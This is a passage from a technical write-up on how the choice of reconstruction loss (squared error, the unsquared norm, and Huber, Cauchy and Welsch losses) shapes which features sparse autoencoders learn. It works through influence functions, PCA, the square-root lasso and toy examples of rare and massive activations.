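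Leverage is a familiar problem in linear regression, and with fixed codes, fitting the decoder is a linear regression. The codes are the predictors and the activation is the response. For regression with a general loss, Loh splits the influence of an observation into a factor for its residual and a factor for its position. With a one-dimensional response $y$ and the code vector $z$ as the predictors, the formula is

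$$\mathrm{IF}(z, y) = \frac{\psi(r)}{\mathbb{E}[\psi'(r)]} \cdot \left(\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]\right)^{-1} z .$$

A bounded score limits the residual factor but not the position factor, so the gross-error sensitivity is still infinite. *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* (2022) reports the same pattern for a more sophisticated family of regression estimators, whose influence is bounded in the response but not in the predictors.

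An L1 penalty on an SAE's codes does not remove leverage. With $\lambda = 1$, shrinkage only lowers a code of 100 to 99.5. Öllerer and colleagues find that in regression, such penalties change the shape of the influence function much less than the loss does, and that even absolute error combined with an L1 penalty has a breakdown point of one observation. Their result doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, because their penalty applies to the regression coefficients, which correspond to the atoms rather than the codes.

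Giving less weight to observations with extreme predictors works in regression. Loh describes estimators that multiply each observation's term by a weight $w(z)$ chosen so that $w(z)z$ stays bounded. In a dictionary, one could divide each token's term by the length of its code.

A robust reconstruction loss doesn't by itself limit the pull of an example with a large code. In *Multi-view Intact Space Learning*, for example, Xu, Tao and Xu (2019) learn a shared code for several descriptions of the same object and measure the reconstruction error with the Cauchy loss, $\log(1 + \lVert r\rVert^2/c^2)$. When their algorithm updates the reconstruction matrix, which acts as the decoder, it gives each example the weight $1/(c^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2)$, so an example with a very large residual has little effect. But the weight depends only on the residual, so among examples with equal residuals, the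 one with the largest code still pulls hardest on the matrix.

### One atom fitted by squared error

For a single atom, we can work out the influence exactly without holding the code fixed. Suppose the activations have mean zero, and take an SAE with one atom $d$ of length one, no bias, and a code $d \cdot x$ that may be negative. The squared error on a token is $\lVert x\rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. Its average is smallest when $d$ is the direction along which the activations vary most. This is the first principal direction in principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising high-dimensional data.

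Let $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ be the principal directions and $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 \ge \ldots$ the variances along them, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. (These have nothing to do with the sparsity penalty, which also goes by $\lambda$.) Putting a share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens at one activation $x$ changes the matrix to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma + \varepsilon\, xx^\top .$$

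When a symmetric matrix changes slightly, its first eigenvector turns towards $v_j$ by the cross term between $v_1$ and $v_j$ in the change, divided by the gap $\lambda_1 - \lambda_j$. The original matrix has no cross terms between its own principal directions, so only $xx^\top$ contributes, and the influence is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \sum_{j \ge 2} \frac{(v_1 \cdot x)(v_j \cdot x)}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_j}\, v_j .$$

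Leyder, Raymaekers and Verdonck (2023), in *Generalized Spherical Principal Component Analysis*, derive this formula as a special case of a more general one. The formula again multiplies the code by the residual, since $v_1 \cdot x$ is the code and the numbers $v_j \cdot x$ are the components of the residual, but it now also divides by the gap in variance between directions. When two directions have nearly equal variance, this gap is small, so a slight change in the data is enough to turn the atom.

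Suppose two dimensions have eigenvalues 2 and 1, and one token in 10,000 lies at $x = (30, 10)$. The influence is $30 \times 10/(2-1) = 300$, so the atom should turn by about $0.0001 \times 300 = 0.03$ radians, or 1.7°. Solving for the new eigenvector exactly gives 0.028. The turn is small, but only 0.01% of the tokens cause it. If the eigenvalues were 2 and 1.9, the influence would be ten times as large.

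An activation that lies along $v_1$ has no influence on the direction, however large it is, because the atom already reconstructs it perfectly. Among activations of a given length in this two-dimensional example, those halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the most influence, because they have both a large code and a large residual.

### How the pull grows with size

Now multiply an activation by $t$ and keep its direction. The code and the residual both grow by a factor of $t$, so the pull grows as $t^2$ under squared error. Under the unsquared norm only the code counts, and the pull grows as $t$. If one first divides each activation by its own length, the pull doesn't change at all. For the atom at $v_1$, the scores are:

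| Activation | Squared error | Unsquared norm | Squared error, tokens normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| (30, 10) | 300 | 30 | 0.3 |
| (300, 100) | 30,000 | 300 | 0.3 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because converting a score to an angle requires dividing by the curvature of the loss, which differs between columns. The growth rates also apply to a full SAE, provided the same atoms stay active. The match is exact if the SAE has no biases, and approximate for very large activations if it does.

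A massive activation that points the same way as an ordinary one but is 100 times as long pulls 10,000 times as hard under squared error, 100 times as hard under the unsquared norm, and equally hard after normalisation. Under squared error, one such token in 10,000 therefore pulls as hard as all the ordinary tokens combined. The formula $pa^2$ describes the same trade-off between frequency and size.

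Normalising the tokens bounds the influence of any one activation. Leyder and colleagues calculate a gross-error sensitivity of 2.91 for normally distributed data with variances in the ratio 2 to 1, as in the example above. The activation at $(30, 10)$ has an influence of about 1.75, so one such token in 10,000 would turn the atom by less than 0.0002 radians, compared with 0.03 without normalisation.

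Normalising here means dividing each token's activation vector by its own length. Anthropic's recipe instead divides all activations by one constant, which preserves the ratios between their lengths, so a massive activation keeps its full advantage.

The unsquared norm falls between the two, and its influence is unbounded because of leverage. Sando and Hino (2020) make this point in *Modal Principal Component Analysis* about a version of PCA that minimises unsquared residuals. This version reduces the effect of outliers, but one sufficiently large outlier can still ruin the estimate.

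### Where the linear approximation fails

An influence function is a derivative, so it can be badly wrong about changes that aren't small. With one token in 1,000 at $(30, 10)$, the formula gives a turn of 0.3 radians, but the atom actually turns by 0.16. With one in 100, the formula gives 3 radians, nearly a half turn, but the atom turns by 0.29. No share of tokens at that point could turn it by more than 0.32 radians, because at that angle it points straight at them. The approximation is good only while $\varepsilon\lVert x\rVert^2$ is small compared with the gap between the eigenvalues.

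Loh's notes reproduce a textbook rule of thumb that, for M-estimators of a typical value, the linear approximation is quite accurate when the share of contaminated data is at most a quarter of the breakdown point, and usable up to half of it. A direction can't go to infinity, as an estimate of a typical value can, so Sando and Hino count it as broken when added points can turn it by 90°. By that standard, an atom fitted by squared error has a breakdown point of zero, so the rule of thumb doesn't help here.

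An activation can change which atom is best even when its influence function is zero. If one token in 10,000 lies at $(0, 1000)$, its code is zero, so its influence on the atom is zero. But it raises the variance along $v_2$ from 1 to about 101, which makes $v_2$ the best atom. Under squared error, this happens once the token's distance exceeds about 100. Under the unsquared norm, the distance must be about 3,300 if the other activations are normally distributed. After normalisation, one token in 10,000 is not enough at any distance, but $v_2$ would become the best atom if about 15% of the tokens lay along it.

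In a similar simulation, Leyder and colleagues generated points in four dimensions with variances of 8, 4, 2 and 1, drew 10% or 20% of the points from a cluster displaced along the fourth axis, and estimated the first three principal directions. Ordinary PCA failed, with one of its three directions nearly perpendicular to the space it should have found. PCA on normalised points also failed. Normalising bounds the influence of each point, but when a tenth of the data points the same way, the combined influence is still large.

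An SAE is also harder to analyse because its training problem is non-convex, so it can have several separate solutions, each better than anything nearby. In its review of the theory, *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* notes that breakdown is much harder to characterise for non-convex losses.

An influence function describes how one solution shifts, but it doesn't show whether another solution has become better or whether training would find it. In the one-atom example, if the distant token lies between about 3,300 and 8,000 along $v_2$, the best atom under the unsquared norm is $v_2$. But $v_1$ is still better than any nearby atom, so training that starts near $v_1$ would stay there.

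Dead atoms, which never fire, cause a more technical problem. The general formula for influence multiplies the score by the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. A dead atom has no effect on the loss, so its entries in that matrix are all zero and the inverse doesn't exist. We therefore can't use the theory to work out what would make a dead atom fire again.

The encoder also changes during training, whereas the predictors in regression are fixed data. Under squared error, the score for the encoder weights of an active atom is $(d_j \cdot r)(x - b)$, again leaving out a constant. It contains both the residual and the activation, so for large activations it also grows as $t^2$, and as $t$ under the unsquared norm. Training the encoder therefore doesn't change the growth rates, but it can change which atoms fire on a token, and a derivative cannot capture that switch.

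The encoder's ReLU does not limit the influence of extreme inputs. Futami, Sato and Sugiyama (2017), in *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, analysed neural networks fitted by a standard Bayesian method. An extreme input had unbounded influence on the weights of a ReLU network but bounded influence if the network used tanh, which levels off. Extreme target values had unbounded influence in regression networks with either function. An SAE's input is also its target, so an extreme activation is both an extreme input and an extreme target.

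Under squared error, a token that the SAE reconstructs perfectly has no pull, however large its code. Influence at the end of training is therefore a poor guide to how a dictionary formed. Massive activations may have pulled very hard early on, until an atom came to represent them and their residuals and pull shrank. Adding a few more of them would now change little, but removing all of them would remove the reason for that atom. They also hold the atom in place, because if it turned away from them, their residuals would return and be multiplied by very large codes.

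### Contamination or signal

Robust statistics treats outliers as contamination. In the model that Loh attributes to Peter Huber, the data come from a mixture $(1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon H$, where $F_0$ is the distribution of interest and $H$ can be any distribution. A good estimator describes $F_0$ almost as if $H$ were absent. The case for the Huber estimate, and for low gross-error sensitivity in general, depends on that goal.

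The language model computes every activation and none is a recording error, so activations don't come divided into good data and contamination. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, its tokens are formally the same as contamination with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, and whether to treat them that way depends on what the researcher is looking for. Someone who wants to know what a model represents about its text may choose to ignore massive activations that are mostly independent of the input, while someone studying attention sinks would want to keep them. Hardly anyone would want to discard a feature for Arabic script just because most of the training text is in English.

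A robust loss may even help the dictionary learn rare concepts with activations of ordinary size, because massive activations then have less influence on the atoms. However, the loss depends on the size of the residual, which can be large either because the activation is unusually large or because the dictionary has no atom for a feature that is active on that token. A feature the SAE hasn't learned yet can therefore look like an outlier. Robust losses don't separate these cases, because they are designed to discount large residuals whatever the cause.

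Low influence can also make outliers easier to find. Loh warns that several outliers can mask each other, so that a method for rejecting them rejects none. Something similar happens in the two-dimensional example when 1% of the tokens are at $(30, 10)$. The atom fitted by squared error turns so far towards them that their residual is only 0.9 long, less than the typical residual of an ordinary token. If the atom had stayed at $v_1$, their residual would be 10, which would make them easy to spot.

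A researcher could therefore find an unusual feature by reading the atoms, if its tokens pull hard enough to get one, or by searching the residuals if they don't. Interpretability work with SAEs mostly relies on the atoms, so a strong pull helps when it comes from a feature the researcher cares about and hurts otherwise.

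## What changes when the norm is not squared

A simple way to weaken the pull of a large residual is to leave out the square, so that the SAE minimises the average length of its residuals. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs with a loss of this kind on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. For an activation $x$, their loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

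with $\lambda = 0.1$. This is the usual L1 objective without the square. Removing the square changes the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. Depending on where one takes the root, it can also change how much each token counts, and that is what gives some features an advantage over others.

### The argument from scale

Suppose all the activations at a layer become $\alpha$ times as long. The SAE can keep up by multiplying its codes and biases by $\alpha$, which also multiplies its residuals by $\alpha$. The squared objective becomes

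$$\alpha^2\lVert r\rVert^2 + \alpha\lambda\sum_i z_i = \alpha^2\left(\lVert r\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\sum_i z_i\right),$$

which is the original objective with a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$. If one layer has activations ten times as long as another's, the same $\lambda$ is effectively ten times weaker there. The unsquared objective becomes $\alpha\left(\lVert r\rVert + \lambda\sum_i z_i\right)$, so the best SAE stays the same apart from the rescaling.

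The post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* describes the L1 loss in the original SAE recipe as inconsistent across layers. It reports that the number of active atoms correlates with the length of the activations. This inconsistency matters to anyone who wants to use one setting across a whole model. The post's proposed fix greatly reduced the correlation.

The results from Pythia-70M fit the scale argument. Between the first and last layers of the residual stream, the average sum of the codes rose from 11 to 35, but the average number of active atoms stayed between 54 and 108 with no steady trend. Across all parts of the model, however, Marks and colleagues report averages ranging from 3 active atoms for the embeddings to 215 for one attention block. An objective that ignores scale doesn't guarantee equal sparsity, because some activations also take more atoms to reconstruct than others.

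Another way to deal with scale is to rescale the activations before training, as Anthropic's recipe does. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller offer a similar option in *dictionary_learning*, a software library for training SAEs. It sets the mean squared length of the activations to 1, which they describe as very helpful for reusing settings across layers and models. Dividing the squared error by the variance of the activations overcorrects, because the reconstruction term then no longer depends on $\alpha$ while the penalty still grows with it. Since rescaling works with squared error too, the scale argument is not enough reason to give up the square.

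### One root per token or one per batch

There are two ways to remove the square when training on a batch of $n$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert r_t\rVert, \qquad L_{\text{batch}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert r_t\rVert^2}.$$

Both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the scale argument supports them equally. But their gradients differ:

$$\nabla L_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{\nabla\lVert r_t\rVert^2}{2\lVert r_t\rVert}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{batch}} = \frac{1}{2L_{\text{batch}}}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \nabla\lVert r_t\rVert^2 .$$

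If the square root is taken once over the whole batch, it scales every token's squared-error gradient by the same factor. The direction of the reconstruction gradient stays the same, and only its strength relative to the sparsity penalty changes. An L1 SAE at a stationary point of this loss with penalty $\lambda$ is therefore also at a stationary point of the squared-error loss with penalty $2\lambda L_{\text{batch}}$. TopK has no sparsity penalty, so the root does not change which dictionary is best.

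Taking the square root separately for each token gives each token its own weight, $1/\lVert r_t\rVert$. A token with a residual of length 30 gets a sixth of the weight of one with a residual of length 5. These weights change during training as the residuals change.

The batch root behaves slightly differently in small batches, and with one token per batch the two losses are identical. Marks and colleagues used batches of 16,384 tokens. If one token in such a batch had a residual of length 1,000 and the rest had residuals of length 5, the root would rise from 5 to about 9.3, which would nearly halve the weight of every token in the batch.

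*Sparse Feature Circuits* gives its loss for a single activation, which most naturally means taking one square root per token, although the paper doesn't specify how it averages over tokens. The code can also differ from the formula. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, include a copy of *dictionary_learning* with their own code. Its standard trainer minimises squared error and computes the average length of the tokens' residuals only for logging. Finding out which norm produced a given SAE therefore requires checking the version of the code that trained it.

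The same copy also uses the per-token weighting to initialize a TopK SAE's decoder bias. It sets the bias to the geometric median of a batch, the point with the smallest average distance to the activations. It finds this point by repeatedly averaging the activations, weighting each by one over its distance from the current guess. If an SAE had no atoms and only a bias to fit, the best bias would be the mean under squared error and the geometric median under the per-token norm.

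### New prices for the three features

From here on, "unsquared norm" means one root per token. If the SAE reconstructed everything else perfectly, leaving out a feature of size $a$ would leave a residual of length $a$ on the tokens where it fires, so its price would be $pa$ instead of $pa^2$. In practice an SAE always misses other things too. Suppose these leave a background residual of length $r_0$, perpendicular to the feature. Leaving the feature out lengthens the residual from $r_0$ to $\sqrt{r_0^2 + a^2}$, so the price is

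$$p\left(\sqrt{r_0^2 + a^2} - r_0\right).$$

This formula gives the following penalties for the three invented features. A is common and small, B is rare and large, and C is rare and moderate in size.

| Loss | A | B | C | A:B | A:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 1.1 | 250 |
| Unsquared, $r_0 = 0$ | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 33 | 500 |
| Unsquared, $r_0 = 5$ | 0.0099 | 0.0025 | 0.000039 | 3.9 | 257 |
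| Unsquared, $r_0 = 50$ | 0.0010 | 0.00083 | 0.0000040 | 1.2 | 250 |

Only the ratios are comparable between rows. With a background of 5, B drops from nearly equal to A to about a quarter of A's value, while C stays about as far below A as it was under squared error. Dropping the square therefore gives a rare, very large feature less priority, but it does not help a rare concept of ordinary size.

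The table also shows that the effect depends on $r_0$, the length of the residual already present on a feature's tokens. Omitting a feature much smaller than $r_0$ raises the average loss by approximately $pa^2/(2r_0)$, which ranks features exactly as squared error does if $r_0$ is the same for all of them. Omitting a feature much larger than $r_0$ raises it by approximately $p(a - r_0)$, which grows only linearly with the feature's size.

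In real SAEs, that residual is often long. At an FVU of 0.35, its typical length is 59% of the typical distance between an activation and the mean. If 100 perpendicular features of equal size made up that distance, each would be a tenth as long, or about a sixth of the residual's length. Features this small relative to the residual would rank nearly the same under either norm. The features most at risk from the unsquared norm are the few that are larger than the whole residual.

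How much a feature reduces the loss now also depends on which tokens it appears on. If C fires on tokens that the SAE otherwise reconstructs well, with a background of 1, the reduction rises to 0.00012, about three times what it was at a background of 5. If its tokens have a background of 20, the reduction falls to 0.00001. So the unsquared norm favors a rare concept that occurs in text the SAE already reconstructs well, and works against one that occurs in text it reconstructs badly.

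The penalties for missing perpendicular features add up under squared error but not under the unsquared norm. Suppose an SAE misses two perpendicular features of size 3 and there is no background error. If they occur on different tokens, the two residuals have a total length of 6. If they occur on the same token, the residual has a length of about 4.2. The total squared error is 18 in both cases. The unsquared norm therefore penalizes errors less when they are concentrated on a few tokens, so a list of separate penalties for each feature is only an approximate guide to the best dictionary.

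The unsquared norm can also affect how dead atoms are replaced, even in an SAE trained on squared error. The standard trainer in Pach and colleagues' copy of the library can periodically point dead atoms at the activations of randomly chosen tokens, with each token's chance of selection proportional to the length of its residual. A token with a residual of length 30 is six times as likely to be chosen as one with a residual of length 5. If the chance were proportional to the squared length, it would be 36 times as likely.

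### Shrinkage that follows the residual

An L1 penalty also behaves differently once the square is gone. Take a token with one active feature of size $a$ and a perpendicular background $r_0$. If the atom points in the right direction, the best code minimises

$$\sqrt{r_0^2 + (a-z)^2} + \lambda z .$$

Write $u = a - z$ for the shrinkage, the amount by which the code falls short. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u/\sqrt{r_0^2 + u^2} = \lambda$, and therefore

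$$u = \frac{\lambda r_0}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}$$

for $\lambda$ below 1. Features smaller than $u$ get a code of zero. If $\lambda$ is 1 or more, no atom is ever worth using.

Under squared error the shrinkage is $\lambda/2$ on every token, whereas under the unsquared norm it is proportional to the background, so there is none when the background is zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the unsquared norm gives a shrinkage of about 0.5 when the background is 5 and about 5 when the background is 50.

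Statisticians call this way of choosing a code the square-root lasso. The ordinary lasso minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty on the regression coefficients, and its best penalty weight depends on the noise level, which is usually unknown. Taking the square root of the squared error makes the threshold scale with the noise, so the same penalty weight suits quiet and noisy data. For an SAE with a fixed dictionary, each token is a separate regression in which the atoms are the predictors, the code holds the coefficients, and whatever the dictionary cannot reconstruct acts as noise.

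As training improves the reconstruction, the threshold falls and smaller features can begin to fire. If the background falls from 20 to 5, for example, the threshold falls from 2.0 to 0.5. But on a token with a very large residual, the threshold may be too high for any feature of ordinary size. Treating the unexplained part of an activation as noise is also questionable when it contains features that the SAE has not learned yet. A real encoder can follow the formula only roughly, because each atom has a fixed bias and the residual's length is not available to the encoder in advance.

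Unlike squared error with an L1 penalty, the unsquared loss also limits the number of active atoms. At the best code, the cosine of the angle between each active atom and the residual is $\lambda$. The squares of a vector's cosines with perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so at most $1/\lambda^2$ perpendicular atoms can be active at once, or 100 for $\lambda = 0.1$. Real atoms overlap and real encoders don't find the best code, which may be why some of the attention SAEs for Pythia-70M averaged well over 100 active atoms.

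The penalty also changes the prices. Including it, an atom of the right direction saves

$$p\left(\sqrt{r_0^2+a^2} - \lambda a - r_0\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a background of 5, A is worth 0.0024 and B 0.0022, so they are nearly equal again. The norm still matters, because under squared error with the same threshold of 0.5, B would be worth 3.5 times as much as A. The L1 penalty favours large features under both losses, and dropping the square roughly cancels that advantage here.

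### The hedging example again

When only one of two correlated features has an atom, squared error tilts that atom towards the other feature. Chanin and colleagues attribute the tilt to squared error rewarding an imperfect reconstruction of both features over a perfect reconstruction of one. They analyze only squared error, but the same toy model is easy to solve for the unsquared norm.

As before, $f_1$ is active alone on 30% of tokens, both features are active on 10%, and the atom makes an angle $\theta$ with $f_1$. The residual has length $\sin\theta$ when $f_1$ is alone and $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$ when both are active, for angles between 0° and 45°. The average loss is

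$$L(\theta) = 0.3\sin\theta + 0.1(\cos\theta - \sin\theta) = 0.2\sin\theta + 0.1\cos\theta .$$

This is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where it equals 0.1, and angles outside this range do no better. The best atom is therefore $f_1$ itself, whereas squared error tilts it by 16.8°. A small tilt adds $0.3\theta$ to the error on tokens with $f_1$ alone and removes only about $0.1\theta$ from the error on tokens with both features. Under squared error, the added error was proportional to $\theta^2$, so some tilt always reduced the total error.

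The exact answer depends on perfect reconstruction being possible when $f_1$ is alone. A background residual perpendicular to both features brings the tilt back:

| Length of background residual | Tilt under the unsquared norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 0.1 | 2.1° |
| 0.3 | 6.5° |
| 1 | 14.6° |
| 5 | 16.7° |

Both features have length 1. A background of the same length removes most of the improvement, and with a background of length 5 the tilt is almost the same as under squared error. The background rounds off the sharp corner in the loss at $\theta = 0$, so small errors again add little to the loss. SAEs for language models leave substantial residuals, so dropping the square would probably reduce hedging much less in practice than in the clean example.

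Minimizing the unsquared norm can also give the wrong direction. Chanin and colleagues consider another version, where $f_1$ is active alone on 10% of tokens and both features are active on 30%. The unsquared loss is smallest when the atom is tilted 45° from $f_1$, exactly along $f_1 + f_2$. This is slightly further from $f_1$ than the tilt of about 40° that squared error gives. With no background, the atom switches from $f_1$ to the sum when the probability that both features are active exceeds about 71% of the probability that $f_1$ is active alone. The atom reconstructs one kind of token perfectly instead of compromising between the two, so it matches a true feature only if that kind of token contains a single feature.

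### Evidence from trained networks

We know of no study that trained language-model SAEs with both norms, kept everything else the same, and compared the features they recovered.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* shows that SAEs trained with an unsquared loss can be useful. On Pythia-70M's residual stream, they explained between 85% and 96% of the variance, and crowdworkers rated their atoms as significantly more interpretable than neurons. In tests of subject-verb agreement, about 100 components, mostly atoms, accounted for the majority of Pythia's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But both comparisons are between atoms and neurons, not between SAEs trained with different losses. Marks and colleagues also used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, but these differ from the Pythia SAEs in language model, encoder and width, so comparing the two sets wouldn't isolate the effect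 of the norm.

*Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Lai, Zou and Lerman, 2019) directly compares squared and unsquared residuals, though outside interpretability. Lai, Zou and Lerman trained autoencoders to find unusual examples in five collections of images and documents. In each experiment they took one category as normal and mixed in outliers from other categories, numbering between 10% and 90% of the normal examples. The autoencoder should reconstruct normal examples well and outliers badly. Ordinary autoencoders gave comparable results with either type of residual, and both did worse than a network with an extra layer designed to find a low-dimensional subspace in the presence of outliers.

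This result suggests that removing the square may not do much. But these autoencoders had no sparse code, and Lai and colleagues scored them on finding outliers, not on recovering particular directions. The outliers also differed from the other data more in content than in size. In two of the image collections, for example, all pixel values lay between −1 and 1, so no image could be hundreds of times larger than another. The unsquared norm should matter most when residual lengths vary widely, as they can when a language model has massive activations.

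### Making the comparison fair

An SAE trained with either norm has an advantage when scored by that same norm. Suppose one SAE leaves a residual of length 5 on every token, while another leaves a residual of length 4 on 99 of every 100 tokens and 50 on the other one. The average lengths are 5 and 4.46, so the second SAE is better by the unsquared norm. The average squared lengths are 25 and about 41, so the first is better by squared error and by FVU. A researcher should report both scores, but cannot tell from either which SAE is better for interpretability.

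The SAEs also need the same sparsity. One could train SAEs at many values of $\lambda$ for each loss and compare those with equal L0. Using the same $\lambda$ for both losses would not match their sparsity, because $\lambda$ is dimensionless in the unsquared loss and has units of length in the squared one. TopK makes matching sparsity easier, since every SAE with the same $k$ has the same limit on active atoms. Even with equal average L0, L1 SAEs trained with the two losses might still use their active atoms on different tokens, because the unsquared threshold depends on the residual.

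A good experiment would include the batch root as a third loss, alongside squared error and the token root. Under TopK, the batch root and squared error have the same best dictionary, so any consistent difference between their results would come from the training procedure. A further difference between the batch root and the token root would suggest that reweighting tokens had an effect.

Training details could blur this comparison. The TopK trainer in Pach and colleagues' copy of the library limits the norm of each batch's overall gradient to 1, which already restrains batches with very large errors and affects losses differently if their gradients differ in size. The unsquared loss's gradient also does not shrink as a residual approaches zero, so a learning rate that suits squared error could make an unsquared SAE jitter around its solution. Adding a small constant $\epsilon^2$ under the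 root smooths the loss at zero, but it affects the loss like a background residual of length $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is too large, the loss behaves like squared error again.

Downstream measures give a more neutral view of reconstruction. They include the rise in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the reconstruction moves the model's predicted probabilities. Gao and colleagues found that squared error followed a clean power law with both measures when they held sparsity fixed and changed only the number of atoms. But when they compared different methods, TopK's advantage was larger in downstream loss than in squared error. A relationship measured under one training loss may therefore not hold under another.

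A missing rare feature can still have little effect on average downstream loss. If leaving out C raised the model's prediction loss by 1 on every token where C is active, the average would rise by only 0.0001. To detect the omission, researchers would have to measure the loss separately on the tokens where the feature is active, which requires knowing where those tokens are.

The true features are known in synthetic activations, but the choice of norm matters only if their sizes vary much more than they do by default in *SynthSAEBench*. A better test would include common small features and rare large ones, too few dictionary atoms to represent them all, and a background residual of known length.

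For such a test, suppose B fires on one token in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000, and the background is 5. Under squared error, leaving out B adds 0.18 to the average loss and leaving out A adds 0.1, so a TopK SAE with one atom to spare should learn B. Under the unsquared norm, leaving out B adds 0.0051 and leaving out A adds 0.0099, so the SAE should learn A. With the batch root it should learn B, as under squared error.

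## Losses that cap large errors and losses that amplify them

Dropping the square from squared error changes how much every token counts. Some losses from robust statistics instead treat ordinary residuals much as squared error does and reduce a token's weight only when its residual exceeds a scale the researcher chooses. Researchers can also choose losses that give the worst-reconstructed tokens even more weight than squared error does, in the hope that rare concepts are among them.

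### How much weight each loss gives a token

If a loss $\rho$ depends only on the length of the residual, its gradient on a token is the gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ multiplied by a weight, $\rho'(\lVert r\rVert)/\lVert r\rVert$. Under squared error every token has weight 1. Three robust losses, each with a scale $c$, give these weights:

| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Huber | $\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ up to $c$, then $c\lVert r\rVert - \tfrac12c^2$ | $\min(1,\ c/\lVert r\rVert)$ |
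| Cauchy | $\tfrac{c^2}{2}\log\left(1 + \lVert r\rVert^2/c^2\right)$ | $1/\left(1 + \lVert r\rVert^2/c^2\right)$ |
| Welsch | $\tfrac{c^2}{2}\left(1 - e^{-\lVert r\rVert^2/c^2}\right)$ | $e^{-\lVert r\rVert^2/c^2}$ |

All three are close to $\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ when the residual is much shorter than $c$. They differ in what happens beyond it. For $c = 10$, the weight times the length of the residual gives the following pulls:

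| Length of residual | Squared | Huber | Cauchy | Welsch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 | about 0 |

The Huber pull levels off as the error grows. The Cauchy and Welsch pulls rise and then fall back towards zero, so statisticians call these losses redescending. Xu and colleagues used the Cauchy loss for their multi-view data. The Welsch loss is also called correntropy, after engineers' name for a measure of similarity, the average of $e^{-\lVert r\rVert^2/c^2}$. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising this average.

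None of these weights depends on the code, so a token with a large code still has leverage. The scale $c$ matters as much as the choice of loss. When $c$ is very large, all three losses turn into squared error, and when it is very small, the Huber loss turns into a multiple of the unsquared norm.

The absolute error, $\sum_j |r_j|$, adds up the error coordinate by coordinate and gives each coordinate the weight $1/|r_j|$, so the loss depends on a feature's direction relative to the axes. Suppose an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream leaves out a feature of length 30 and reconstructs everything else perfectly. The omission adds 30 to the loss if the feature lies along one axis and 1,440 if it is spread evenly over all of them. Massive activations are concentrated in a few dimensions, so absolute error gives them especially little weight.

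### What capping does to the three features

Take the invented features A (common and small), B (rare and large) and C (rare and moderate) again, with a perpendicular background residual of length 5 and a scale of 10. On the tokens where a missing feature fires, the residual is then 5.1 long for A, 30.4 for B and 5.4 for C. The prices are:

| Loss | A | B | C | A:B | A:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
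| Half squared error | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0002 | 1.1 | 250 |
| Huber | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.0002 | 2.1 | 250 |
| Cauchy | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.00016 | 3.8 | 253 |
| Welsch | 0.039 | 0.0039 | 0.00015 | 10 | 254 |

The Huber loss roughly halves B's value relative to A's, and the Welsch loss cuts it to about a tenth of A's. C's position barely changes, because a token missing C has nearly the same residual as any other token. A cap can affect C only indirectly, by freeing an atom that would otherwise have gone to B.

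Under absolute error, A is worth about three times as much as B if all the features are spread evenly over the coordinates and the background is normally distributed. If B lies along a single axis instead, A is worth about 128 times as much. The ratio for C stays near 250 to 1.

### How a missing feature stays missing

These differences in loss compare a finished dictionary that has the feature with one that doesn't. Training has to add the feature in small steps, and the first steps may barely reduce a redescending loss.

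When an atom begins to reconstruct a small share $s$ of a feature, the loss falls by about $s\,p\,w\,a^2$, where $w$ is the weight of the feature's tokens while the feature is still missing. Under the Welsch loss, $w$ is about 0.0001 for B, so $p\,w\,a^2$ is 0.0000086. For C, $w$ is 0.75 and $p\,w\,a^2$ is 0.0003. The initial pull towards C is therefore 35 times as strong as the pull towards B, even though fully representing B would reduce the loss 25 times as much as fully representing C. Training would probably give a spare atom to C and leave B out.

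If something gets the atom past this obstacle, the pull towards B becomes much stronger. When the atom already reconstructs two thirds of B, the pull to increase its contribution is about 1,000 times as strong as it was at the start. The Cauchy loss hardly has this problem here, because its weights fall much more slowly. Its initial pull towards B is about 28 times its pull towards C. Under the Huber loss, the pull towards a missing feature never falls as the feature gets larger.

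The trap may be useful if B is a massive activation that carries little information about the text, but rare concepts can also fall into it, even when each is of moderate size. Suppose the SAE is missing 50 perpendicular features of size 3 on the same token in a rare kind of text, such as an unfamiliar language. The residual is then about 21.8 long, and the Welsch weight is 0.009, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary token. Each feature is hard to learn because the other 49 are also missing. Under the Huber loss, the weight would still be 0.46.

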